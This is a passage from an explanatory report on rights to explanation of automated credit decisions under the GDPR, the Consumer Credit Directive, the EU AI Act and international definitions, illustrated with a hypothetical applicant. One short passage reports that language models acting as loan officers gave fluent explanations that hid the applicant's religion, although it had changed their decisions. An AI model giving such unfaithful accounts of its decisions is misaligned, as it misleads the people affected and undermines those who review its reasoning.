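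It is less clear whether the lender must say what difference her address made. The English text of the judgment requires only that people can understand "which" of their data the controller used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but a press release isn't binding. Requiring both seems the better reading, because listing the data used doesn't explain the result.

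Before the judges ruled, the CJEU's Advocate General, Jean Richard de la Tour, advised them that the controller should also describe how it weighted its criteria. He also proposed that the information be complete enough for the person to verify that the method really led to the result. The judges repeated neither requirement, but they confirmed that people can check their own data under another part of Article 15, which would help Ana if the lender had her old address.

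CK therefore has a right to a faithful explanation but no clear right to the information she would need to test it. By contrast, the GDPR lets a data protection authority demand all the information it needs for its work.

### Trade secrets

D&B had relied on trade secrecy, supported by an Austrian law that generally denied people access to their data where access would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see.

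*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on consumer law, calls this a first step, since consumers still have no direct right to learn how agencies weight their data. De la Tour thought conflicts with trade secrecy would be uncommon, because people don't need the algorithm itself.

That is plausible for large models but not for very small ones. Suppose the lender tells every refused applicant their score and how it would change if any one of the three facts were different. Ana's letter would reveal four of the eight rows in the lender's table. A letter to a refused applicant with no steady job, a short history and an address outside the district would reveal the other four, so a competitor could rebuild the whole model from those two letters.

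### The Consumer Credit Directive

Ana also has a newer right, because she applied for a consumer loan. Article 18(8) of the European Union's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive entitles consumers to "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of their creditworthiness assessment if it involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. This is part of a right to human intervention, which also lets consumers express their views and ask for a review.

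This differs from the GDPR in three ways that help applicants:

| | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Where "explanation" appears | In a recital | In an article |
| Role of automation | The decision rests "solely" on it, or a lender draws strongly on an automated score | The assessment "involves" it |
| What the controller or lender explains | The logic involved in the automated decision | The creditworthiness assessment, including the effects of the processing on the decision |

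The second difference matters most because if a loan officer had reconsidered Ana's score before refusing her, Article 22 of the GDPR might not apply, but Article 18(8) still would. The third gives her a good argument that the lender must explain its pass mark as well as its model. The Directive probably wouldn't have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract isn't a loan.

The GDPR applies directly, whereas a directive, according to the Library of Congress' *European Union* (2023), binds member states to a result and leaves the means to them. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 48* (2023), they had to adopt their national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* lists France, Slovakia and Denmark among the countries that have fully written the Directive into national law. The right has therefore applied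 for only about two weeks, and what counts as explaining "logic" or "effects" will probably depend heavily on how the CJEU reads the GDPR. Górski argues that the GDPR should guide the interpretation because the wording is similar, and thinks that Article 18(8) displaces the AI Act's right to explanation for credit scoring.

### Explanation or justification

Górski doubts that a refused borrower needs a technical explanation. The argument borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reaches a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons they can give for it). People expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not to describe which neurons fired or how their mind wandered. A judge who relies on an expert can't just write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit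 score should have to meet a similar standard.

On this view, feature weights and similar explanations mainly help developers. In research that Górski cites, lawyers saw texts in which software had marked the passages that mattered most to a model, and they were unsure how to interpret the markings. Moerel and Storm (2018) had already argued in *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* that both sides in the GDPR dispute were missing the broader context of the controller's accountability.

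Ana's case shows why a justification would be useful. The explanation "A long credit history counts against people who live in your district" is faithful and easy to understand, but she can't tell from it whether the lender is allowed to treat her this way. The Consumer Credit Directive requires an assessment to use relevant information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. If the lender had to justify its rule, it would need to show how the district fits that description, which it might be unable to do.

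But a justification can sound reasonable without describing how the decision was made, like the invented letter about dependence on credit. This matters less with judges, because an appeal court can review the reasons they gave, and later courts may follow those reasons. The reasons in a lender's letter don't change the lender's model, which will score the next applicant the same way. CK had already received a plausible account that didn't match her profiling, and the CJEU's requirement to explain what the controller "actually applied" is meant for such cases.

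One of Górski's own examples, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, shows how a justification can become a reason not to examine the model at all. American courts accepted that the COMPAS reoffending score could remain unexplained because it was proprietary and the decision had a separate rationale.

Górski also suggests that language models could in principle write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against errors. Language models playing loan officers have produced fluent explanations that omitted the applicant's religion, even though it had changed their decisions. A system for writing persuasive letters would make the problem worse unless somebody checked the letters against the scoring model.

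These objections apply to justifications that replace explanations. Górski's title suggests such a replacement, but the paper's stated position is that the right should include a legal justification as well as a technical explanation, which is much easier to defend. The lender would first tell Ana truthfully how her address affected her score, and then say why it thinks the law permits this.

Ana would still have to contest the answer herself. Edwards and Veale (2018) warn in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that individual rights in privacy law have tended to put an unreasonable burden on the average person. CK won her case against D&B in October 2019, but in February 2025 the CJEU sent the question of what D&B had to tell her back to the court in Vienna.

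## The EU AI Act: one word for several different duties

The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive give rights to borrowers like Ana. The AI Act mainly regulates AI systems as products, so most of the information it requires goes to authorities or to companies that buy and use a system. It uses the word "transparency" for several duties, which differ in who provides the information, who receives it, and whether it concerns a system, a model or one decision.

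### A definition in the preamble

Article 3 of the Act defines dozens of terms, but not transparency, explainability or interpretability. Recital 27, which the online commentary *Transparency Obligations* quotes, comes closest to a definition. In that recital, transparency means developing and using AI systems in a way that "allows appropriate traceability and explainability". It also means making people aware that they are interacting with an AI system, informing deployers of the system's capabilities and limitations, and informing affected persons about their rights.

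This sense of transparency is much broader than the one in the working vocabulary, because it includes explainability. A lender that gave applicants a clear notice and a list of their rights would still fall short if nobody could explain its scores. But "appropriate" does not specify how much explainability is enough.

The definition of transparency was originally in an article of the draft Act. Mondaq's *The Legal Implications of Transparency Related to Artificial Intelligence* quotes almost the same words from Article 4a of the June 2023 version, where transparency was one of six principles for all AI systems. In the final Act, the definition appears only in the preamble, so it creates no duty by itself. The right to an explanation in the GDPR had been moved to the preamble in much the same way.

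The binding duties are narrower. Articles 11, 13, 14 and 86 concern only high-risk systems.

| Provision | Who owes what to whom | When | What it concerns | In the working vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider owes authorities a technical file | Before the system goes on the market, with updates | The system, including its models | Transparency, perhaps including a global explanation |
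| Article 13 | The provider owes deployers output they can interpret, and instructions for use | By the time it supplies the system | The system and its outputs | Transparency and some explainability |
| Article 14 | The provider owes deployers a system that people can oversee | Throughout the system's use | The system and its outputs | Explainability for the overseer |
| Article 50 | Providers and deployers owe notices or markings to people who encounter AI or AI-made content | By the first contact | The presence of a system, or the origin of content | Transparency |
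| Article 53 | The provider of a general-purpose model owes documentation to authorities and to companies that build on the model, and a summary of the training content to the public | From the model's release, with updates | The model | Transparency |
| Article 86 | The deployer owes the affected person an explanation | After the decision, if the person asks | One decision, and the system's part in it | Explainability, mostly local |

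Söderlund, whose doctoral thesis examines AI transparency in EU law as a "floating signifier", distinguishes transparency for individuals from transparency for oversight bodies. The duties in the table that serve individuals are mainly those in Articles 50 and 86, and only Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation.

### The technical file

Article 11 requires a provider to write technical documentation before putting a high-risk system on the market, so that authorities can check whether the system complies with the Act. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) summarises the contents as design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability. Annex IV specifically requires the provider to describe the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimises for and the relevance of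 the different parameters.

Whether this amounts to a global explanation depends on how strictly an authority reads "general logic". Ana's lender could put its whole scoring formula in the file. The provider of the payment-fraud model could write that the model adds up the results of 250 decision trees trained on past transactions. That would be true, but it would describe the type of model without explaining how any input affects the result.

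The requirement to describe the relevance of the parameters supports a stricter reading. "Parameters" more plausibly refers to the factors the system takes into account than to the numbers a model learns in training, because the second meaning would require the provider of a large neural network to comment on billions of them. On the first meaning, the fraud model's provider would have to explain at least roughly how much each of its 87 inputs matters.

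Ana has no right under Article 11 to see the file, however good it is.

### Interpreting an output

Article 13 comes closest to using "transparent" for a property of the system itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system's operation must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers must be able to interpret the output, but not necessarily the model. A provider can therefore sell a system with an opaque model, as long as deployers get enough help to interpret and use its outputs.

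"Interpret" could mean two things here. To interpret Ana's score of 40, a loan officer might need to know what the number stands for, such as how many past borrowers with that score repaid, or might need to know why Ana scored 40. People can interpret a temperature reading of 39°C in the first sense without knowing how a thermometer works or what caused the fever.

The article's list of contents for the instructions for use suggests that its drafters distinguished interpreting an output from explaining it. One item is information that enables deployers to interpret the output, and another is the system's technical capability to provide information "relevant to explain its output". Both items apply only "where applicable", so a system may have no such capability. This favours the weaker reading, in which deployers need to know what an output means but not always what produced it.

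artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* page supports the stronger reading. According to the recital, the design of a high-risk system should enable deployers to understand how the system works. But the recital can't remove the words "where applicable" from the article.

Article 13 also requires the type and degree of transparency to be appropriate for meeting the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter. These include the deployer's duty to assign competent people to oversee the system, so a provider has to consider what those people need.

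Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for signs that something has gone wrong, interpret its outputs correctly and override them. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

An officer who knows only what a score of 40 means can't do this well in Ana's case. To see that the refusal is questionable, the officer must know that Ana's long credit history counted against her because of her address. A chart of average effects wouldn't show that. Article 14 therefore gives the lender a good reason to demand local explanations from its supplier, even though the article doesn't expressly require them.

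But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments with apartment prices showed that more information doesn't always improve oversight. A provider could comply better with Article 14 by showing the officer one unusual interaction instead of the whole model.

### How the wording changed

The mixture of terms dates from the Commission's 2021 proposal. In a recital justifying the regulation of AI in law enforcement, the Commission warned that people might be unable to defend their rights if AI systems were not "sufficiently transparent, explainable and documented". But the proposed product rule, Article 13, already concerned only the ability to interpret output. The proposal gave affected persons no right to an explanation.

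The European Parliament's version of June 2023 connected transparency, interpretability and explanation. Its Article 13 treated transparency as making output interpretable, so that the organisation using a system could explain decisions to the people affected. A new Article 68c gave those people a right to an explanation covering the "main parameters" of the decision and the related input data.

Negotiators later separated the two articles again. Article 13 returned to a wording close to the Commission's, and the right to an explanation became Article 86. The final right no longer refers to Article 13 or to input data, and covers the "main elements" of a decision instead of its main parameters.

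AlgoSoc describes the right to explanation as entering the Act "relatively quietly", while negotiators argued about banned uses and generative AI. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, states in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it successfully called for the right.

A deployer can owe an explanation without having the information to give one, because Article 13 ties transparency to the duties in Section 3 of Chapter III, while the duty to explain is in Article 86, in Chapter IX. If a lender buys its scoring system, the supplier can argue that it only has to help the lender's staff use the scores, not help the lender explain them to applicants. The lender can reply that Recital 72 refers to all of a deployer's duties under the Act, but a prudent lender would also require help with explanations in its purchase contract.

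### Notices and general-purpose models

Article 50 requires notices and markings. The European Commission divides the duties between providers and deployers:

| Providers must | Deployers must tell people about |
|---|---|
| Design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI | Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation that they are exposed to |
| Add machine-readable marks to AI-generated or manipulated content | Deepfakes |
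| | AI text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or has editorial control |

None of these duties requires an organisation to explain an output. If Ana applied for her loan through a chatbot, Article 50 would entitle her to know she was dealing with a machine. It probably wouldn't entitle her to know about the scoring model behind it, because she doesn't interact with that model directly. Notice of the model comes from Article 26, which requires deployers to tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes.

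Article 53 covers providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. The name of the information they provide depends on who receives it. In the list of annexes published by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, Annex XI contains "technical documentation" for the authorities, and Annex XII contains "transparency information" for companies that build the model into their own systems. Both annexes concern documents about a model, not explanations of particular outputs.

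Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The duty to mark AI-made content therefore falls on the provider of the finished system, which may not be the company that developed the model.

Suppose a software company builds a credit-scoring system on another firm's language model and sells it to Ana's lender. The model's developer owes the software company documentation about the model, and the software company owes the lender instructions for the system. The lender owes Ana an explanation, although it is two companies away from the developer. Each company could meet its documentation duty and still not know why Ana scored 40.

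### Explaining one decision

The European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the text of the right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers all the areas listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure.

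Article 86 doesn't require the decision to rest "solely" on automated processing, so a loan officer's involvement would not rule it out. It also expressly covers how the model is used in the decision-making procedure, so the lender would have to tell Ana whether the system refused her automatically or only advised an officer.

It is harder to say what counts as a "main element". The lender might argue that it only has to tell Ana that she scored 40 and needed 60. This argument has some support, because "main parameters" and "input data" were in the June 2023 version but were later removed. But the explanation has to be meaningful, and Ana can do almost nothing with those two numbers. BEUC holds that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. This seems the better reading, and it would require the lender to tell Ana which facts decided her score, including the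 district.

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Ana can rely on Article 15 of the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, so she would probably get little from Article 86. AlgoSoc says it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR for this reason.

Article 86 would be more useful to a job applicant. If a recruiter considers an AI system's ranking of the candidates and then rejects one of them, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the candidate could still ask under Article 86 what role the ranking played.

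### Matching methods to articles

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation methods suit which articles. A legal expert among them coded each provision by its audience, by what someone has to explain, and by whether the explanation comes before or after a decision. They then translated the provisions into properties that an explanation should have:

| | Article 86 | Articles 13–14 | Article 11 and Annex IV |
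|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Local | Both | Global |
| Timing | After the decision | Both | Before use |
| Includes no irrelevant inputs | Required | Preferable | Required |
| Leaves out no relevant inputs | Required | Required | Required |
| Covers the model's full reasoning | Not required | Required within reason | Required |
| Similar for similar cases | Required | Required | Required |
| Hard to manipulate | Partly required | Required | Required |
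| Short | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Detailed | Not required | Not required | Required |

Most of this is interpretation. Article 86 doesn't mention stability or manipulation, for example, and the coding relies on the stricter reading of Article 11, under which a technical file contains a global explanation. Still, the coding is useful for compliance because it shows that a method suited to one article can be useless for another. For instance, a partial dependence chart can't explain why Ana was refused, and a letter giving her that explanation wouldn't document the whole system.

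Sovrano and colleagues scored ten post-hoc methods that appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys, giving each a mark from 1 to 5 on seven properties. To calculate a method's score for an article, they divided the marks by 5 and averaged them within three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), with less weight for properties that the article only partly requires. They then averaged the three groups. A method with the wrong scope or timing for an article gets no score for that article.

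SHAP, a popular way to calculate Shapley values, illustrates the arithmetic for Article 86. It has two marks of 5 for faithfulness, two marks of 4 for robustness and a 3 for brevity:

(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80

| Article | Highest overall scores |
|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13–14 | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, partial dependence 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, partial dependence 0.70 |

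Anchors finds short rules that hold in most similar cases, and RuleSHAP uses Shapley values to build a set of rules.

Sovrano and colleagues set the marks without running experiments. They asked the chatbot ChatGPT for first estimates, compared these with the research literature and settled their own disagreements by rereading it together. They changed every one of the chatbot's marks, though its estimates may still have influenced the final ones. They warn that the marks are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods, and that a high mark doesn't prove legal compliance.

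In a sensitivity test, changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't affect the rankings. The test didn't vary the marks, which are less certain than the weights. Under the same formula, DiCE, a method that generates counterfactuals, also scores 0.67 for Article 86. Raising its stability mark from 1 to 2 would move it from a tie for third place to second. SHAP would still rank first after a change like that.

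A high score for SHAP is also weak evidence that Ana would get the explanation Article 86 entitles her to. Her Shapley values make her credit history look minor and don't include the pass mark or the system's role in the procedure. None of the ten methods can describe the lender's procedure, because they explain only the model. Sovrano and colleagues leave tests in real deployments to future work.

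### Which duties apply in December 2026

The rules for high-risk systems like the lender's were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It came into force on 27 July, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
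| Article 53, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50, notices and markings | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2), machine-readable marks from generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 86, explanation of a decision | 2 August 2026 on paper, but with doubtful effect |
| Articles 11, 13, 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit | 2 December 2027 |
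| Articles 11, 13, 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Companies therefore already have to label deepfakes and document general-purpose models, but the lender's supplier doesn't yet have to make a credit score interpretable. According to the *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the short extension for machine-readable marks does not cover the other duties in Article 50.

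It is hard to tell whether the Omnibus delays Article 86. The Omnibus delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read alone, Article 86 therefore keeps the Act's general starting date and has applied since August. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium, gave the same date for the Article 86 right before the Omnibus.

Two other provisions make this doubtful. One is Article 6, which classifies the uses listed in Annex III as high-risk. Article 6 is in the delayed Section 1, so a lender can argue that no system is legally high-risk on this basis before December 2027. Someone in Ana's position could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

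The other is Article 111(2), which is a bigger problem for her. If a company put a high-risk system on the market or into service before the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to that system's operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Taylor Wessing notes that "operator" includes deployers. The lender's system is already in use, so on a literal reading Article 86 doesn't bind the lender now and won't in 2028 unless the design changes significantly.

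The lender probably has the stronger case, because Article 111(2) limits the application of "this Regulation", which includes Article 86. The argument against this literal reading relies on the Omnibus's recitals, where the European Parliament and Council explain the exception as time for providers to adapt, and refer to certification and other product requirements. An affected person's right to an explanation is not a product requirement, so the exception arguably should not cover it.

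The Act is stricter about old systems in the public sector. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed.

### Guidelines and standards

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) cover only the duties in Article 50, although the title suggests a wider scope. A lender could learn from them when to label a chatbot or a deepfake, but little about how to make a score interpretable or explain a refusal.

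The amended Act also requires guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, whose subjects include the technical file, interpretable output and human oversight. It does not require guidelines on Article 86, so lenders may have to wait for a court to define "main element".

Harmonised standards could define "sufficiently transparent" in terms that providers can test. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers. The rest were still in development, so no harmonised standard yet specified what a deployer must be able to understand about an output.

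Providers of general-purpose models have a voluntary code of practice instead. Its transparency chapter consists mainly of commitments to document the model and share the documents, so the code uses "transparency" in nearly the same sense as the working vocabulary. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to standards, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

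### Two cases from Bulgaria

Two Bulgarian courts have asked the CJEU about Article 86. In case C-806/24, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that Article 86(1) covers the company's automated fee calculation, and raised questions about its transparency, fairness and human review. The Sofia District Court sent the CJEU 17 questions on 25 November 2024, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025).

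Case C-245/25 arose from an insurance dispute. According to PAI, an online database of AI laws, the Bulgarian court is asking whether software used in expert reports is a high-risk AI system, and whether evidence produced with AI is admissible and reliable.

Both cases were pending in May 2026, when Smith concluded in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) that neither could succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet". Smith sees structural problems in both cases as well as bad timing.

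Some of the difficulties are clear from the Act's text. Article 86 had not begun to apply when either court sent its questions. Annex III covers creditworthiness but not the calculation of phone bills, and software that only applies a tariff written by people may not be an AI system. In the insurance case, the expert who uses the software doesn't necessarily make the decision that affects the claimant, and Article 86 gives a right only against the deployer that makes that decision.

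The CJEU could therefore decide both cases without explaining what "main elements" means. The ruling might still help the customer in C-806/24, because the Sofia court also asked about the EU's directives on unfair contract terms and consumer rights.

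## Principles, standards and laws outside the EU's two main acts

A lender with customers outside the EU will meet the words transparency, explainability and interpretability in many texts besides the GDPR and the AI Act. Six of them are especially influential:

- The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains principles that member governments last revised in May 2024.
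- UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021.
- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in 2024, along with an explanatory report.
- The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from NIST, the American standards agency. Its definitions are in the chapter available as NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023).
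- ISO/IEC 22989 is a general vocabulary from two international standards bodies, with the title ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022).
- ISO/IEC TS 6254 is a technical specification on explainability, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in September of that year.

Only the Convention is a treaty. It requires the states that ratify it to adopt or keep their own measures, so someone in Ana's position would normally still need to rely on a national law. Its definitions are in the explanatory report, which isn't binding. *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* notes that the OECD's principles aren't legally binding either.

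TS 6254 is the only one of the six texts that defines "global" and "local". For the other five, the entries in that column of the table are interpretations.

| Term | Definition in brief | Object | Audience | Global or local | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: transparency and explainability | Meaningful information about the system and, where feasible and useful, about what led to an output | System and output | Stakeholders, including affected people | Both | No |
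| UNESCO: transparency | Insight into how each stage of a system came about, and possibly into the factors behind one decision | System and output | People in general | Both | No |
| UNESCO: explainability | Making outcomes intelligible, along with the working of each algorithmic component | Output and model | Not specified | Both | No |
| Council of Europe: transparency | Openness and clarity in governing AI, with decision-making processes that people can understand | System and its governance | Those who build and run AI and, where appropriate, others | Mostly global | The duty binds states, the definition doesn't |
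| Council of Europe: explainability | Understandable explanations of why a system produces an output | Output | Not specified | Mostly local | No |
| Council of Europe: interpretability | Ability to understand how a system makes its predictions or decisions | System | Experts and non-experts | Both | No |
| NIST: transparency | Availability of information about a system and its outputs | System and output | People who interact with the system | Both | No |
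| NIST: explainability | A representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation | System | Operators, overseers and users | Mostly global | No |
| NIST: interpretability | The meaning of an output, given the system's purpose | Output | Operators, overseers and users | Mostly local | No |
| ISO/IEC 22989: transparency | Making appropriate information about a system available | System | Relevant stakeholders | Mostly global | No |
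| ISO/IEC 22989: explainability | Expressing the important factors behind results so that people can understand them | Output | Humans | Mostly local | No |
| TS 6254: transparency | Communicating appropriate information about a system | System | Relevant stakeholders | Mostly global | No |
| TS 6254: explainability | Enabling people to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour | System | A given human audience | Both | No |
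| TS 6254: intrinsic interpretability | Criteria and decision process that are intelligible in the model's own structure | Model | Not specified | Global | No |

The Council of Europe treats interpretability as a property of a system, NIST as a property of an output, and ISO and IEC as a property of a model.

### The OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe

The OECD's principle 1.3 has the heading "Transparency and explainability". Under it, the organisations and individuals that build or run AI should provide meaningful information:

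- to give people a general understanding of AI systems, including their capabilities and limitations;
- to make people aware that they are interacting with AI, including at work;
- where feasible and useful, to help affected people understand an output, through plain information on the data and the "factors, processes and/or logic" behind it;
- to enable anyone whom the system adversely affects to challenge its output.

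General information and notices count as transparency in the working vocabulary. Helping someone understand or challenge an output usually takes a local explanation. The OECD Recommendation doesn't make this distinction. It defines five other terms but neither transparency nor explainability, and the word "explainability" appears in the principle's heading but not in its text.

The OECD presents the 2024 revision as a clarification of what information people should get, but the revision also weakened the principle in one respect. The 2019 wording referred to the factors *and* the logic behind a decision, and connected them to people's ability to challenge it. The current wording uses "and/or", and applies only where providing the information is feasible and useful.

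A list of factors such as Ana's job, credit history and address wouldn't enable her to understand the output, which is the stated purpose. A lender would therefore have a weak case for leaving out how the factors combine. The item on challenging an output also has no exception for what isn't feasible, so a lender with an opaque model should still give applicants something they can use, such as the data it held about them.

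The OECD has been much more influential in defining an AI system. It says that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition. It gave them no definition of transparency to borrow, but it may have influenced which word policymakers prefer. Beaudouin and colleagues observed in 2020 that most policy documents, including the OECD's, referred to "explainability", while data scientists preferred "interpretability".

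UNESCO's Recommendation defines explainability very broadly. The definition covers making a system's outcome intelligible, but also the understandability of the inputs, outputs and functioning of each algorithmic building block, including how that block contributes to the outcome. The requirement for building blocks resembles Lipton's decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for every part of a model. It would be very hard to meet for the payment-fraud model, because someone would have to make sense of each of its 250 decision trees. UNESCO softens the requirement by adding that outcomes and the processes behind them should *aim* to be understandable, as appropriate to the context.

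UNESCO's accounts of transparency and explainability overlap, because transparency may include insight into the factors that affect a specific decision. Telling Ana in a letter that her district counted against her would therefore be an example of both.

Article 8 of the Council of Europe's Convention requires states to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight", adapted to context and risk, but defines neither term. The explanatory report describes transparency as openness and clarity in how people govern AI systems, and treats explainability and interpretability as two aspects of it. Explainability is the capacity to give understandable explanations of *why* a system produces its outputs, as far as technically feasible. Interpretability is the ability to understand *how* a system makes its predictions or decisions. NIST instead links explainability to "how" and interpretability to "why".

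### NIST's "what", "how" and "why"

NIST describes transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics that support each other, and gives each of them a question. Applied to Ana's refusal, the scheme looks like this:

| Question | NIST's term | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in the system? | Transparency | A model scored Ana 40 from three facts, and the lender refused her |
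| How did the system make the decision? | Explainability | Inside the district, the model adds 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 20 for a long credit history |
| Why did it make the decision, and what does the decision mean to the user? | Interpretability | A score of 40 is supposed to mean that she is less likely to repay than the lender requires |

NIST defines interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". Many computer scientists use the word differently. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any specific output. That is roughly what NIST calls explainability. A supplier that promised Ana's lender an "interpretable" model in the computer scientists'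 sense could deliver the two-line formula without explaining what a score of 40 indicates about repayment.

Computer scientists don't all disagree with NIST. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, define interpretability as a system's ability to provide meaning to a human in understandable terms. But even authors who agree that the words differ may connect them to opposite questions:

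| Source | Term for "how" | Term for "why" |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Explainability | Interpretability |
| Council of Europe's explanatory report | Interpretability | Explainability |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | None | Explainability |

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) also associates interpretability with how a model made a decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, associates explanation with why a decision was made. In *What goes into an explanation?*, it calls an account of the reasons behind a decision a "rationale explanation".

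A company that writes an "interpretability report" for an American customer could reuse much of the content in Europe, but the report might need a different title there.

The questions also overlap. "Why did Ana score 40?" can mean either what caused the score or what the score is for. NIST defines interpretability by the meaning of an output, but it suggests remedying poor interpretability by describing why the system made a particular prediction, which is a local explanation in the working vocabulary. The AI Act's requirement that deployers be able to "interpret" an output is ambiguous in the same way.

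Transparency, as NIST describes it, may also overlap with explainability. It includes the structure of the model and how people made decisions about the system, so an answer to "what happened" may already contain much of the "how".

NIST doesn't keep to its own definition either. Earlier in the same chapter, it warns that organisations may face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability. A developer may have to give up some accuracy to keep a model's structure simple. But if interpretability is the meaning of an output, as NIST defines it, there is little reason to expect a trade-off, because telling a loan officer how many past borrowers with a score of 40 repaid wouldn't make the model less accurate. NIST therefore seems to be using the computer scientists' meaning, a property of the model's structure, in the same chapter that replaces it.

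### How NIST's definitions changed

The scheme of three questions was not NIST's first attempt. *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes a 2020 draft paper that proposed four principles for explainable AI:

- A system should deliver evidence or reasons for all its outputs.
- The explanation should be understandable to the individual user.
- The explanation should correctly reflect how the system generated the output.
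- The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, or when it is confident enough in its output.

This draft treated the reasons for an output as part of explanation, whereas the 2023 framework defines interpretability as covering the "why". The draft also required explanations to be correct, which is the same as requiring faithfulness. The 2023 definitions don't include that requirement, although the framework refers readers to the paper on the four principles.

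The draft also listed five kinds of explanation, one of which is meant to generate trust and acceptance by society. That purpose can conflict with correctness. For example, the invented letter telling Ana that her long record suggests she depends on credit might well help her accept the refusal.

The next version was NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a draft dated 15 October of that year. It connected each term to something that people lack:

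| Term | What people lack | What an organisation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Information | Document the system in a standard way and answer users' questions |
| Explainability | Technical background | Describe how the model works at the user's level of skill |
| Interpretability | A sense of what the output means | Communicate the interpretation that the designers intended |

This is arguably clearer than "what", "how" and "why", because it shows that the remedies differ. Ana needs information if she doesn't know that a model scored her, but more documents won't help if she has the formula and can't read it. The draft makes the same point when it warns that transparency may cause information overload and doesn't guarantee explainability or interpretability.

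But the draft defined transparency in two ways. In its overview of how people perceive AI systems, it defined transparency as whether the output is "sufficient to evaluate compliance". A few pages later, it defined transparency as the extent to which information about the system, including its training data, structure and intended use, is available to a decision-maker who is judging it. Suppose Ana's lender publishes all of that information, but its system outputs only a score. The lender is transparent by the second definition but not the first, because nobody can evaluate its compliance from a score of 40.

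The 2023 framework dropped compliance from the definition. Information now has to be available to the people who interact with a system, even if they don't know they are doing so, rather than to a decision-maker. This is an improvement for applicants, and the new definition is very close to the meaning of transparency in the working vocabulary.

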